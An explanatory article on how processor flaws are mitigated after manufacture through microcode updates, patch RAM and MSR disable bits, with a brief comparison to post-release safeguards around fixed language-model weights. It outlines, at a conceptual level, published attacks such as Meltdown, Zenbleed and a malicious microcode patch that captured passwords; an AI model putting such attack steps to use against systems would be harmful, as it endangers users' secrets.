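# Microcode updates and disable switches for processor flaws, compared with safeguards around fixed AI model weights

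## What is fixed in a processor or an AI model, and what can still be changed

A processor is the chip that carries out a computer program's instructions. Its maker etches the circuits into silicon, and they cannot be changed after the chip leaves the factory. Nearly every design contains mistakes. Makers list the ones they find as errata, which Intel defines as design defects or errors that may cause a processor to deviate from its published specifications. The *RemembERR* database contains 1,128 distinct errata published between 2008 and 2022 by Intel (for its Core processors) and AMD. The makers suggested no workaround for 35.9% of the Intel entries and 28.1% of the AMD entries.

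Many of the other flaws can be repaired without changing the circuits. The maker can ship a microcode update, a file that replaces some of the processor's internal low-level instructions, or identify a switch that turns off the faulty feature. Operating system and compiler developers can also make software avoid the flaw.

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, present a similar problem. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input into output. A provider that discovers bad behaviour after release can leave the weights unchanged and instead add written instructions, add a filter, or adjust the model's internal signals while it runs. How closely these repairs resemble those for processors depends first on what is fixed in each case and what can still be changed.

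### One instruction's path through a processor

To add two numbers, a processor fetches the add instruction from memory, decodes it, executes it and commits the result, which makes the sum visible to the rest of the program. Decoding translates the instruction into micro-operations, small steps that the hardware can perform directly. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways to build a decoder. A hardwired decoder is a logic circuit that produces the control signals itself. It is fast, but correcting it means changing the hardware. A microcoded decoder looks up prepared steps, called microcode, in a small memory on the chip. This is slower, but designers can correct an instruction late in development by changing the contents of the memory.

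x86 processors, which Intel and AMD make for PCs and servers, use both hardwired decoding and microcode. In AMD's K8 and K10 designs, which date from 2003 to 2013, hardwired decoding translates frequent instructions, such as arithmetic and logic, into at most three micro-operations each. Uncommon or complex instructions go to the microcode, and hardwired decoding pauses until the microcode has finished. The microcode also handles exceptional events such as division by zero.

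Most Intel processors have a comparable split. *CustomProcessingUnit* (Borrello, Easdon and colleagues, 2023) describes several simple decoders for instructions that become one micro-operation, a complex decoder for those that become one to four, and a microcode sequencer for the most complex instructions, which can expand into more than 50. Simple instructions such as add don't use microcode. The sequencer handles instructions such as cpuid, which reports the processor's identity and features, and wrmsr, which writes to its control registers.

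Most of a processor's machinery is fixed, including the decoders, the arithmetic units and most of the microcode, which sits in read-only memory. The exception is the patch RAM, a small writable memory for replacement microcode. On Intel's Goldmont design, which Borrello and colleagues reverse-engineered, the read-only memory has room for 7,936 groups of three micro-operations and the patch RAM for 128, about 1.6% as many. Patch RAM loses its contents at power-off, so the computer has to load the replacement again at every start. Intel has had an update mechanism since the Pentium Pro of 1995 and AMD since the K7 of 1999. Koppe and colleagues think the division bug in Intel's Pentium, which came to light in 1994, pushed makers towards such mechanisms.

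The other writable part is a set of privileged control registers, called model-specific registers (MSRs) because they configure a particular processor model. Some of their bits, nicknamed "chicken bits", turn off or restrict a feature. *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) describes these bits as previously undisclosed knobs for restricting what a processor does after release.

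### Speculative execution and the cache

A processor can work on many instructions at once. Intel's Skylake chips, in Hill and colleagues' example, can issue four instructions every clock cycle and have up to 224 in progress. To keep that many going, a processor has to guess. When a program reaches a branch ("if x equals 1, do this, otherwise do that") and x hasn't yet arrived from main memory, the processor predicts the answer and continues on that basis, which is called speculative execution. A fetch from main memory takes about 300 cycles, according to MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 23* (2025), the notes of an operating systems course, so a correct guess avoids a long wait.

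The processor keeps the results of its guesses provisional until it commits, or "retires", the instructions that produced them. It retires instructions in program order, and only once they can no longer be cancelled. After a wrong guess, it discards the provisional register values and restarts on the correct path. Intel's *Hardware Features and Behavior Related to Speculative Execution* (2026) calls the discarded instructions transient. A fault also takes effect only at retirement, so on a vulnerable chip a forbidden memory read can briefly pass its value to later instructions before then.

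Transient instructions don't change a program's results, but they can leave a trace in the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data in blocks called lines. A transient load brings a line into the cache, and the line stays there after the processor discards the load. Reading a line from the nearest cache takes a few cycles, compared with about 300 from main memory, and a program can measure the difference with the processor's cycle counter.

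The MIT notes include a small example of how this leaks data. An attacker wants to learn one secret bit, b, that their program has no permission to read. The program has its own 8,192-byte block of memory, buf.

1. The program flushes the lines that contain buf[0] and buf[4096] out of the cache.
2. It reads the secret anyway. Before the fault takes effect, transient instructions isolate the bit b and load buf[4096 × b]. If b is 0, this brings in the first line; if b is 1, the second.
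3. The fault arrives, and the processor discards the secret along with everything it computed from it.
4. The program times a read from each of the two lines. The faster line is probably the one that the transient load brought in, and its position gives b.

This is a simplified version of Meltdown, the attack made public in 2018 that let ordinary programs read the operating system's protected memory. The program has to survive the fault in step 3. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) describe several ways to do this in *Meltdown*, the simplest of which is to let a second process make the forbidden read and crash. They also tested the cache effect by itself. They set a variable to 84 and placed an access to page 84 of an array after an instruction that raises an exception, so the program should never have reached the access. When they then timed every page of the array, only page 84 was in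 the cache. Spectre branch target injection relies on the same kind of cache trace, but the attacker trains the branch predictor so that a victim program speculatively runs code the attacker has chosen.

Whether any of this is a defect is debatable. Intel (2018) maintained that a processor can be susceptible to these attacks and still work within its intended specification. That seems right by the usual standard, under which a processor is correct if it computes the results that its instruction set specifies, however long it takes. A chip that leaks secrets only through timing meets this standard. Hill and colleagues, who trace the standard to IBM's System/360 of 1964, conclude that it is flawed and call for a new one that rules out such leaks. Restoring the specified behaviour would not repair such a chip, because it already behaves as specified. A repair has to remove or restrict something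 that the chip does by design.

### Where a repair can go

| Place | What changes | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode | Replacement microcode in the patch RAM | The processor's maker |
| MSR switches | A bit that turns off or restricts a feature | Firmware or the operating system sets the bit |
| Firmware | The BIOS or UEFI code that sets up the processor before the operating system starts | The computer or motherboard maker |
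| Operating system | How the system manages memory, switches between programs and uses the processor's controls | The system's developers |
| Compiler and application | The instructions in the program itself | Compiler developers, and whoever rebuilds the program |
| New stepping | The circuits, in a manufactured revision of the design | The processor's maker |

All but the last of these are mitigations, which prevent or limit the harm from a flaw without removing it. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) describes microcode patches as a "symptomatic" fix that works around a bug in hardwired circuits without solving it. A new stepping can remove the flaw, but only for people who buy the new chip, and makers do not always produce one. ServeTheHome's *AMD EPYC 7002 Rome CPUs Hang After Less Than 3 Years* reports on AMD's erratum 1474, in which a processor core fails to wake from a power-saving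 state called CC6 about 1,044 days after the last reset. AMD planned no fix and advised users to disable CC6 or reboot before then.

Operating system developers plan for processor flaws. Deacon (2015), in *Silicon Errata and Software Workarounds*, explains how Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, grades its errata, or known flaws. Category A errata are critical and have no viable workaround, category B errata are significant or critical but have an acceptable one, and category C errata are minor. Linux kernel developers are concerned with category B because some of its workarounds have to go into the operating system.

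The places often depend on one another. Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance* describes an MSR called IA32_SPEC_CTRL, which controls some forms of speculation. Intel added it to existing processors through a microcode update, but it has no effect until software uses it. The same guidance says the operating system should load a newer microcode update if the firmware has supplied an old one. Firmware has the advantage of running first, but developers dealt with Meltdown largely in operating systems and with Spectre branch target injection partly in compilers. It is therefore hard to accept the claim in *From Silicon to Boot Code* (2026) that, after manufacture, firmware is the only accessible place for software-level workarounds.

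For attacks on speculation, Intel's *Retpoline* divides mitigations differently, by how they act. Direct mitigations manipulate the speculation hardware, generally through microcode updates or hardware registers, for example by setting a bit in IA32_SPEC_CTRL. Indirect ones use software to limit what the hardware can do when it speculates. One inserts an LFENCE instruction, a barrier that keeps later instructions from executing, even speculatively, until all earlier ones have completed. Another clamps an array index so that the access stays inside the array even when the processor guesses wrong. Hill and colleagues found that developers were moving from barriers to clamping because barriers slowed some workloads significantly.

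The two sides of this division overlap. An operating system can work on both, by setting MSR bits and by rearranging its own memory. Retpoline, which Intel calls a hybrid, is a code sequence that compilers generate to keep an attacker from steering a branch prediction. It is mostly software, but some processor models need updated microcode before it works reliably.

### What is fixed in a language model

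A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by tables of weights, mixes in information from other tokens, and passes the resulting numbers, called activations, to the next layer. The model then produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

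Running a model reads its weights without changing them, so they stay the same for every user and every token, while the activations depend on the input. Training compares the model's output with a target, adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats this many times.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares changing a model's weights with changing its prompt. The researchers train an original model, with weights θ₀, on 20 facts one after another. Fact number i produces a weight update Δᵢ, so that θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + Δᵢ. They then ask questions that do not include the text of the fact, so any effect of the training has to come from the weights. For comparison, they give the original model a prompt with the fact f in front of the question x. They write the probabilities that this unchanged model assigns to possible answers as π_θ₀(· | f ⊕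 x).

A system prompt works in the second way. The operator places text before the user's input, which changes the activations and therefore the output. A classifier determines whether an input or output is blocked. It can be a separate model that processes the text or a small detector that processes the main model's activations. In steering, software changes the activations while the model runs, for example by adding a fixed list of numbers at one layer, and the later layers compute from the changed values. The term "patch layer" means any changeable part in or around a fixed component that alters its behaviour after release, so it covers these three methods as well as the processor repairs. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), developers are combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails.

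An AI model's weights are fixed only between releases. They are stored in a file, and the provider can retrain the model and release a new one. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the interval between such updates at weeks to months; providers make them centrally and do not retrain after each conversation. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which is about models in a compressed 4-bit format, gives one reason to leave a released file unchanged. Over its life, a released model accumulates benchmark results, integration tests, a red-team review (an organised attempt to make it misbehave) and sometimes an outside sign-off. All of this evidence is about one exact set of weights, so if they change, it is evidence about a different model. The argument should hold for uncompressed models too.

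Releasing new weights is the closest equivalent to releasing a new stepping of a processor, but a provider that runs the model on its own servers can switch every user over at once. Copies that people have already downloaded keep the old weights.

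## How a microcode update changes a finished chip

A microcode update makes the processor leave the built-in microcode in read-only memory (ROM) at chosen points and run replacement steps from the patch RAM, without changing the contents of the ROM.

The idea of changing microcode after sale predates the x86 processor. IBM's System/360 mainframes of 1964 kept their microcode on replaceable sheets of metallised plastic, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the Pentium's circuits. Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, had fixed microcode. Patchable microcode arrived with Intel's P6 family, which began with the Pentium Pro. Gwennap reports in *P6 Microcode Can Be Patched* (1997) that Intel planned the feature only for debugging, but decided to make patches usable in customers' machines after the Pentium's division bug proved expensive.

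### From update file to patch RAM

On a P6 processor, an update goes through these steps:

1. At power-on, the processor starts running its built-in microcode from ROM.
2. The firmware places the update file in memory and writes the file's address to a special register. Only privileged code can do this.
3. The processor fetches the file from that address and decrypts it. Later designs also check a signature before they go any further.
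4. The processor runs an initialisation routine from the file, once. The routine can change the processor's configuration, for example by turning off a faulty feature, and it fills the match registers if the update needs them.
5. The replacement microcode stays in the patch RAM.
6. Whenever execution reaches a microcode address held in a match register, control jumps to the patch RAM. On the P6 this jump takes one clock cycle.
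7. The replacement microcode performs the correct operation and jumps back to the ROM.

Later Intel processors follow the same outline, but the register in step 2 is now an MSR called IA32_BIOS_UPDT_TRIG, and initialisation is more elaborate. Borrello and colleagues found that a decrypted update for Intel's Goldmont design is a list of commands that the processor carries out one at a time. Some commands fill the patch RAM and the match registers. Others configure components elsewhere in the chip, or determine which command runs next based on the processor's current state.

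### Replacing one faulty step

Suppose an instruction has five microcode steps, the third is wrong, and the patch RAM begins at address 8000. The instruction and its addresses are invented.

| Address | Step in ROM |
|---|---|
| 100 | Read the first number |
| 101 | Read the second number |
| 102 | Add them (the designer meant to subtract) |
| 103 | Record whether the result is zero or negative |
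| 104 | Write the result and finish |

The update puts address 102 in a match register and pairs it with 8000. It also puts two steps in the patch RAM. The step at 8000 subtracts the second number from the first, and the step at 8001 jumps to 103. From then on the processor runs 100, 101, 8000, 8001, 103 and 104. The faulty step is still in the ROM at 102, but the processor never executes it.

The return address has to be 103. If the patch jumped back to 102, the match register would divert it again, and the instruction would never finish. Borrello and colleagues wrote a patch that recorded the time and then resumed at the address it had intercepted, so it had to clear its own match register first.

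The repair also slows the instruction down. If the jump to the patch RAM takes one cycle, as on the P6, and the jump back takes another, the instruction takes two extra cycles every time it runs. That hardly matters for a rare instruction, but it could matter for one in a loop that runs many times. If the correction needs more steps than the original, the extra steps add further time.

On real chips, a patch cannot always start exactly at the faulty step. AMD's K8 stores microcode in triads, groups of three operations that share one address, so a match register can intercept only a whole triad (Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues, 2018, *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses*). If the faulty third step were the last operation of a triad, the patch would have to repeat the first two steps. Borrello and colleagues believe that, on Goldmont, only even addresses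 can trigger a match, so a patch for a step at an odd address would have to start one step early.

Wang, Nikolaev and Ravindran (2025), in *reInstruct*, changed a real instruction in this way. On Goldmont, the microcode for rdrand, which returns a random number generated by the hardware, begins at hexadecimal address 428. They placed a single replacement operation at address 7D00 in the patch RAM and set a match register to divert execution there from address 428. After that, rdrand returned 4,407 every time. The patch replaced the whole instruction, so it did not need to jump back.

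### Checking where an update came from

Wang and colleagues then showed why a processor shouldn't accept an update from just anyone. They changed their one operation to a memory read that skipped the usual permission checks. An ordinary program could then use rdrand to read the operating system's memory, and they captured a password this way while another user typed it. The operating system had nothing to log, because the program appeared to be asking only for random numbers.

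The P6 relied mostly on secrecy to prevent this. Its update was a 2,048-byte block with a 48-byte header and 2,000 bytes of encrypted data. Intel encoded different stretches of the data in different ways and filled the unused space with random noise to confuse anyone who tried to break the encryption. The header had a checksum to help firmware developers catch transmission errors, but the processor ignored it. After decryption, the processor executed the result without checking that it was valid microcode. Intel told Gwennap that the encryption would be extremely difficult to break, but Bosch (2020), in *Pentium II Microcode*, found that knowing any two words of the decrypted text was enough to break it.

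Newer processors use a digital signature to check updates. Intel signs each update with a private key, and the processor checks the signature with the matching public key. Borrello and colleagues traced how Goldmont does this. The processor first copies the file into protected memory, probably part of its own cache, where other programs can't alter it during the check. It confirms that the update is for this processor model and that its security version is no lower than that of the update already loaded. The version check prevents an attacker from reloading an old update with a known security flaw.

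The public key comes inside the update file, so an attacker could try to substitute another. To detect a substitution, the processor computes a hash of the key, a short fingerprint of its contents, and compares it with a hash stored in the built-in microcode. It then decrypts the update, hashes the result together with details such as the revision number and target processor, and checks this second hash against the signature. It starts writing to the patch RAM and the match registers only if both checks pass.

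Borrello and colleagues looked for ways around these checks. They leaked parts of a decrypted update but could not get the processor to accept an altered one. Wang and colleagues bypassed the checks by using an old vulnerability in a separate controller on the chip to open a debugging mode, which let them write directly to the patch RAM. AMD's signature check had a weakness, known as EntrySign, that let outsiders forge updates.

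### How much fits in the patch RAM

The P6's patch RAM held 60 micro-operations, and Goldmont's holds 384 in 128 triads. The K8's patch RAM holds 32 triads and its ROM holds 3,840, so a patch can replace less than 1% of the chip's microcode.

Patch RAM has a small capacity partly because it needs much more chip area than ROM to store the same amount. In electron microscope images of a K8, Kollenda and colleagues found that the 32 triads of patch RAM occupied about as much space as 256 triads of ROM, so each writable triad took roughly eight times the area of a fixed one.

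The number of match registers is a separate limit. Intel told Gwennap only that the P6 had more than one. Borrello and colleagues report 64 for Goldmont, while Wang and colleagues report 32, and neither paper explains the difference. A single bug may need several patches, so a processor could run out of match registers before it runs out of patch RAM.

Once either is full, the next fix has to replace an older one or be made elsewhere, such as in the operating system. The oldest chips are likely to reach this point first. When Intel makes a new stepping, it builds the existing patches into the ROM, which leaves the patch RAM free for new bugs, but earlier steppings still need every patch. Gwennap warned that it might be impossible to fully correct the oldest steppings, but hoped the limit would never matter because people find fewer bugs in a design as it ages. Security flaws have not followed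 that pattern as closely. When researchers published Meltdown and Spectre in 2018, many of the affected processors had been on the market for years.

### Loading an update at every start

Patch RAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so the processor next starts with its original microcode, including its bugs. The update can be loaded again by the firmware, by the operating system while it boots, or by an administrator while the system is running.

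On recent machines, the firmware can't leave loading the microcode update to the operating system. *Microcode updates*, a page in the documentation for the open-source firmware project coreboot, explains that Intel's Core 2 processors could start without an update but were unstable. Newer ones barely start, and some need the update before they can set up main memory. Since the fourth generation of Intel Core processors, a table in the firmware has let the chip load an update before it comes out of reset and runs any instructions. Intel's guides for firmware developers define a processor as the silicon plus its microcode update, so by that definition a chip without the update is running out of specification.

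The drawback is that firmware has to contain the right update for the chip. Each stepping of the P6 needed its own update, so covering all five that existed in 1997 would have taken 10 kilobytes of firmware memory. Most firmware vendors included updates for only the latest two or three.

If the firmware is out of date, the operating system can load a newer microcode update early in its own startup. Linux reads the update from the initrd, a package of startup files, and applies it to the first processor core and then to the others. Yu, Petkov and Raj suggest this in *The Linux Microcode Loader* for computers that their makers no longer support. Sleep can erase an update, so Linux also keeps a copy in memory and applies it again when the processor wakes. Wang and colleagues had to turn off power saving to keep their own patches loaded, because the processor's sleep states would have wiped them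 within about 10 milliseconds.

Late loading updates the microcode on a running system, which suits servers that can't easily restart. It is also the riskiest method, and Linux has disabled it by default since version 5.19.

Part of the risk comes from processors that run two threads, or streams of instructions, on one core. The threads share the core's microcode, so when one loads an update, the microcode also changes for the other. Some MSRs exist only because microcode simulates them, and they disappear briefly during the update. If the other thread tries to use one then, the processor raises a fault as though the register did not exist. An instruction can also behave unpredictably if it runs while the update is changing it. Linux reduces the danger by stopping normal work on every core and making them all wait in a loop, but it cannot block some interruptions, such as reports of hardware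 errors.

Waiting doesn't help if the new microcode removes a feature for good. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a computer is running update 1 and its administrator loads update 3, skipping update 2, which had removed an MSR. Any program still using that register gets a fault. This is much less of a problem at startup, when programs don't yet rely on the feature. Yu and colleagues conclude that there is basically no way to declare an update suitable for late loading.

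Intel's *Runtime Microcode Update* (2025) describes a partial solution, a field in the update's header that gives the oldest revision from which a late update is suitable. If revision 10 has a 6 in this field, a computer on revision 6 or later can load it while running, but a computer on revision 5 should wait for a restart. A zero gives no assurance either way, and all updates from before Intel introduced the field have a zero there. The field helps only if Intel correctly judges what running software may depend on.

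As update files grow, late loading can also pause a system long enough to disrupt programs and cause timeouts, according to *x86/microcode*, a change to the Linux kernel (Bae, 2025). The largest Intel updates contain workarounds for both the cores and other parts of the chip, according to coreboot. Bae's change lets supported processors load most of the update while the cores keep working, so Linux stops them only for the final activation. If the preparation fails, Linux uses the older, slower method.

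### Bugs that microcode cannot reach

A match register can intercept only microcode, which most x86 instructions on the P6 don't use. Gwennap did not consider this the main weakness, because simple instructions are the least likely to have bugs and get the most testing. Bugs in specific instructions had tended to appear in the complicated ones that use microcode.

Many errata don't involve a specific instruction. If part of the processor's internals, or its connection to the rest of the computer, fails under certain conditions, there may be no microcode step to correct. An update can sometimes turn the faulty part off, which usually slows the processor. Gwennap wrote in 1997 that a large majority of bugs could not be fixed by an update, even counting those cases. Intel had fixed a handful of P6 bugs with updates, a small percentage of the errata it had reported. These statements cover only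 Intel's first version of the mechanism, not the share of bugs that updates could fix in later processors.

The Pentium's division bug shows how a flaw can lie too deep in the circuits for a microcode update to fix. In each clock cycle, the Pentium's divider worked out two bits of an answer, using seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor to look up the next digit in a table of 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. When a division reached one of them, the error in the remainder became too large for the later steps to correct.

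This happened in only about one in nine billion random divisions, but anyone could reproduce it. Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (1994) suggested typing (4195835 / 3145727) × 3145727 into a spreadsheet. The answer should be 4195835, but a faulty Pentium gave 4195579.

The table was a fixed pattern of transistors, so Intel had to change the circuits in a new stepping. *Intel's $475 million error*, which compares the two versions under a microscope, shows that Intel filled every unused entry with 2, although news reports at the time described the fix as adding the missing entries. This removed the bug and made the table's circuit about a third smaller. Intel eventually offered to replace all the faulty chips it had sold, at a cost of $475 million.

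Sources disagree on whether patchable microcode would have avoided this expense. The coreboot documentation states that an update could have fixed the bug if the Pentium had supported one, but Intel admitted to Gwennap in 1997 that it could not have. Intel's answer deserves more weight because Intel knew the Pentium's microcode, and the admission went against its interest in promoting its new patching feature. Gwennap gives no technical explanation, but timing may be the reason. The faulty lookup was part of a step that the divider completed in a single cycle. On the P6, just jumping to the patch RAM takes one cycle, so a patch that corrected the lookup at each step would have slowed division badly.

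A patch might still have checked the numbers before the division began, as the software workaround did. That workaround looked for divisors that could trigger the flaw and, when it found one, multiplied both numbers by 7/8, which avoids the faulty entries without changing the answer. It slowed programs by less than 5%. It's unclear whether the Pentium's microcode could have done the same, or whether the extra steps would have fitted in a patch RAM the size of the P6's.

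Size may also have determined how Intel handled a bug in FIST, a P6 instruction that stores a floating-point number as an integer. If the number is too large for the integer format, the processor should set a flag that marks the operation as invalid. Collins (1997), in *Inside the Pentium II Math Bug*, found that the Pentium Pro and Pentium II often failed to do so for large negative numbers. They set only a flag for lost precision, which programmers mostly ignore, so the failed conversion could go unnoticed.

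The FIST bug was a natural candidate for a microcode update because the instruction was microcoded and the processor had patch RAM. After a long investigation, Intel instead offered a software workaround and would not say whether microcode could have fixed the bug. Gwennap inferred that the patch would have been too big for the patch RAM, or would have left too little room to fix bugs that Intel had yet to find.

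## How disable bits turn off a faulty feature

When a bug has no faulty microcode step to replace, the maker may still be able to turn off the part of the processor that causes it. A disable bit, or "chicken bit", can make the processor stop using a predictor, a buffer, a power-saving state or another feature, though the faulty circuit stays on the chip.

A faulty feature can be turned off this way only if the designers provided a switch for it. On Intel's P6, according to Gwennap, a special register could turn off many features, including instruction buffers, load and store buffers, and branch prediction. A processor can do without these because they mostly save time. Without branch prediction, for example, a program still gets the right answer but takes longer. A switch for the circuit that adds numbers would be useless, because the program would have no other way to add.

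### Who can set the bits, and why many are undocumented

Designers need such switches while they test a chip. If a prototype stops crashing when they turn off its new predictor, they know where to look for the bug. The switches remain in the chips that customers buy.

Each MSR holds 64 bits and has its own address. A hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, can set these bits, as can firmware, the operating system and microcode updates. The hypervisor restricts its virtual machines' access to MSRs, so someone who rents a virtual machine normally depends on the cloud provider to set a disable bit.

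Firmware can lock some settings before the operating system starts. Kogler, Weber and colleagues studied one such lock on Intel chips in *Finding and Exploiting CPU Features using MSR Templating*. One bit of an MSR turns off the processor's encryption instructions, and the bit next to it locks the setting. The researchers altered the firmware to leave the setting unlocked, then turned off the instructions while a protected program was running. The program fell back on encryption code that leaks information through the cache, and they recovered its key. A switch meant for testing or repair can therefore help an attacker, as another did in the StackWarp attack on AMD processors.

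Kogler and colleagues also searched for MSRs that the makers had not documented. On an AMD Threadripper 1920X, 4,876 of the 5,244 MSRs they found were undocumented. Few of these are likely to be useful switches, since writes had no effect on 96.8% of the undocumented registers that appeared to hold writable settings. On an Intel Core i7-6700K, 105 of 477 MSRs were undocumented.

Manufacturers may use some of these registers only for debugging, and others could expose details the manufacturers want to keep private. A new register can even reveal a security flaw. Kogler and colleagues found microcode updates that added MSRs for a mitigation months before anyone published the vulnerability.

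Documenting a bit also encourages customers to use it, and the maker then has to support that use. When Andrew Cooper, a developer of the Xen hypervisor, discussed the bit that works around a flaw called Zenbleed, he understood AMD's position to be that the bit had been unsupported and unused until then (Cooper, 2023).

### How Zenbleed leaked data

Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, reported Zenbleed to AMD in May 2023 and published it that July. It affects processors based on the Zen 2 design, which AMD used in servers, desktops and laptops.

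The leak involves the processor's vector registers, which hold up to 256 bits each on these chips. Ormandy explains in *Zenbleed* that common operations such as copying memory or measuring the length of a piece of text use these registers, so passwords and encryption keys constantly pass through them.

A vector register has no permanent location on the chip. The processor keeps a pool of storage, called the register file, and a table that records which piece of storage belongs to which register. An instruction called vzeroupper sets the upper halves of the registers to zero, but the processor doesn't write any zeros. It marks the upper halves as zero in the table and releases their storage for other uses. The attack takes advantage of this:

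1. The attacker's program makes the processor guess wrongly at a branch and run vzeroupper speculatively.
2. The processor marks the upper half of a register as zero and releases its storage.
3. The storage can now receive data from another program on the same core.
4. The processor discovers the wrong guess and tries to undo vzeroupper by removing the mark.
5. The upper half of the attacker's register is connected to the released storage again, and the attacker can read whatever is there.

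The attack also needs certain other instructions just before vzeroupper, with precise timing. Ormandy's version leaked about 30 kb per core per second, fast enough to catch passwords as people log in. The attack worked across virtual machines because everything on a core shares one register file. Running only one thread per core did not prevent it.

A Meltdown attacker has to infer a secret from cache timing, but Zenbleed puts the secret directly into a register. Xen's *x86/AMD* (2023), a security advisory, warns that the fault can also, with very low probability, corrupt a program's calculations. Zenbleed is therefore a defect even by the usual standard, which is whether a processor computes correct results.

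### Choosing between microcode and bit 9

AMD had a microcode fix for its EPYC 7002 servers in June 2023, before Ormandy published the flaw. AMD's *Cross-Process Information Leak* dates the firmware with the fix for Ryzen desktop chips to February and March 2024. Until then, owners of those chips could set bit 9 of an MSR called DE_CFG instead. One Ubuntu user reported that their machines had already received the patch, but a reply on Openwall (2023) pointed out that the new microcode package covered only EPYC chips. On other affected chips, that day's new Linux kernel would set the bit.

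Cooper, in *x86/amd*, gives the code that Xen used to choose between the two repairs:

1. If Xen is itself running inside a virtual machine, leave the register alone.
2. If the processor is not a Zen 2, stop.
3. Look up the first microcode revision that fixes this model and compare it with the revision now loaded.
4. If the loaded revision is new enough, clear bit 9 and rely on the microcode.
5. If it is older, or if this Zen 2 model is not on the list, set bit 9.

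Linux makes the same choice, and it logs a request for a microcode update when it sets the bit. In the original Linux fix, *x86/cpu/amd*, Petkov calls microcode the optimal repair and the bit a fallback. Both Linux and Xen check again after a late microcode load, so a server can switch to the microcode repair without restarting.

Sources disagree on what bit 9 turns off. Xen's code describes the feature as floating-point move elimination, a shortcut in which the processor copies one vector register to another by changing its table instead of moving data. Cloudflare, which runs a large network of servers, wrote that the bit stops the processor from speculatively executing certain instructions, such as vzeroupper. Xen's description fits the attack better, because Ormandy's example copies a vector register just before vzeroupper.

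Xen also offered the cruder workaround of disabling AVX, the set of instructions that uses the 256-bit registers. It warned that this would have a significant impact and advised against it for anyone who could use the microcode update or the disable bit.

### What setting the bit costs

Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zenbleed Vulnerability Fix Tested* measured the performance loss on two desktop chips, the 16-core Ryzen 9 3950X and the 6-core Ryzen 5 3600. The testers set bit 9 by hand and compared each chip with the bit set and unset.

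| Program | Effect of setting bit 9 |
|---|---|
| Five games, combined | Less than 1% |
| HandBrake video conversion, x265 format | About 5% slower |
| HandBrake video conversion, x264 format | 10% slower |
| FLAC audio encoder | 7–9% slower |
| NAMD molecular simulation | 9% slower |
| C-Ray image renderer | 16% slower |
| SVT-HEVC video encoder (3950X) | 16% slower |
| POV-Ray image renderer (3950X) | 3.7% faster |
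| Cinebench, all cores (3600) | 5.7% faster |

Turning off a shortcut should not make a program faster, so the last two results suggest that the measurements can vary by several percent. The smaller slowdowns may be partly noise too. The slowdowns of 10% and 16%, which occurred in programs that encode video or render images, are less likely to be noise.

Contrary to what Tom's Hardware expected, AMD's microcode probably does not set the same bit. Doing so would reduce performance by about as much, but Cooper, without giving figures, called the microcode fix "far more performant". Linux and Xen also clear bit 9 once the new microcode is in place, which would undo the repair if the microcode depended on that bit.

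Other disable bits barely slow the processor. On some of AMD's Zen 4 chips, erratum 1485 can cause a false invalid-instruction error. Petkov (2023), in *x86/cpu*, fixed this in Linux by setting one bit in the branch predictor's settings and described the performance impact as negligible.

### Setting the wrong bit, or the right bit on the wrong chip

To change one bit of an MSR, software has to read all 64 bits, change that bit and write all 64 back. Xen's first Zenbleed patch mistakenly prepared the change using a 32-bit number, which also cleared the upper half of the register. According to Cooper, this turned off various workarounds for other Zen 2 errata. Xen's advisory described the effects as unknown because the register's contents are not generally known.

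Linux later set the bit on processors that did not need it. Its developers had moved the Zenbleed check into startup code that runs only on Zen 2 chips, and had removed the check's own test for affected processors. But Linux also ran the check on any AMD processor after a late microcode load, so a late load set the bit on chips of other designs (Allen, 2024, *x86/CPU/AMD*). Allen restored the missing test, and the fix entered Linux in October 2024.

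Allen doesn't report what happened to the affected machines. The mistake was more than a needless slowdown, because the same bit number in the same register can control something quite different on another chip. Cooper had pointed out in 2023 that on other designs this bit has nothing to do with move elimination.

Linux's list of fixed microcode revisions also needed correcting, because it applied each revision number to a range of models when the number was valid for only one stepping. Cooper (2025), in *x86/cpu/amd*, replaced the ranges with exact steppings. The error probably did little harm, because the only wrongly matched chips Cooper could identify were likely prototypes.

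### Floating Point Divider State Sampling

Disable bits can still be useful many years after a chip goes on sale. In April 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw called Floating Point Divider State Sampling (FP-DSS) in its Zen and Zen+ processors, the first of which went on sale in 2017.

The flaw is in the circuit that divides floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions and very large or small values. Petkov explains in *x86/CPU* that the divider can keep partial results from earlier operations, which an attacker's thread can then leak. AMD gave the flaw a severity score of 2.0, or Low, while Zenbleed was rated Medium. AMD reasoned that the attacker can obtain only limited kinds of data and that privileged code seldom uses floating-point operations. The second reason suggests that the operating system's own secrets are at less risk, but it offers less reassurance about other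 users' programs, which may divide floating-point numbers often.

AMD's bulletin lists no microcode update. The operating system has to set bit 9 of a different register, whose address is one below DE_CFG's. Petkov wrote "Fix that with a chicken bit" in the note on the Linux change. Linux's name for the bit includes "denorm fix". Denormals are extremely small floating-point numbers, so AMD may have originally built the switch to fix a problem with them and found a second use for it years later.

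Xen sets the bit too. Cooper (2026) made Xen skip this step when it runs inside a virtual machine, where it could not change the register.

Within days, Linux developers found the same kind of mistake as with Zenbleed. Hutchings (2026), in *x86/CPU*, reported that in older kernels (5.10 to 6.1), the fix set the bit on every generation of Zen. Newer kernels have a separate setup function for each generation, but these older kernels have one function for all generations. Developers had copied the fix into that function without adding a test for the affected models. Hutchings then supplied the test.

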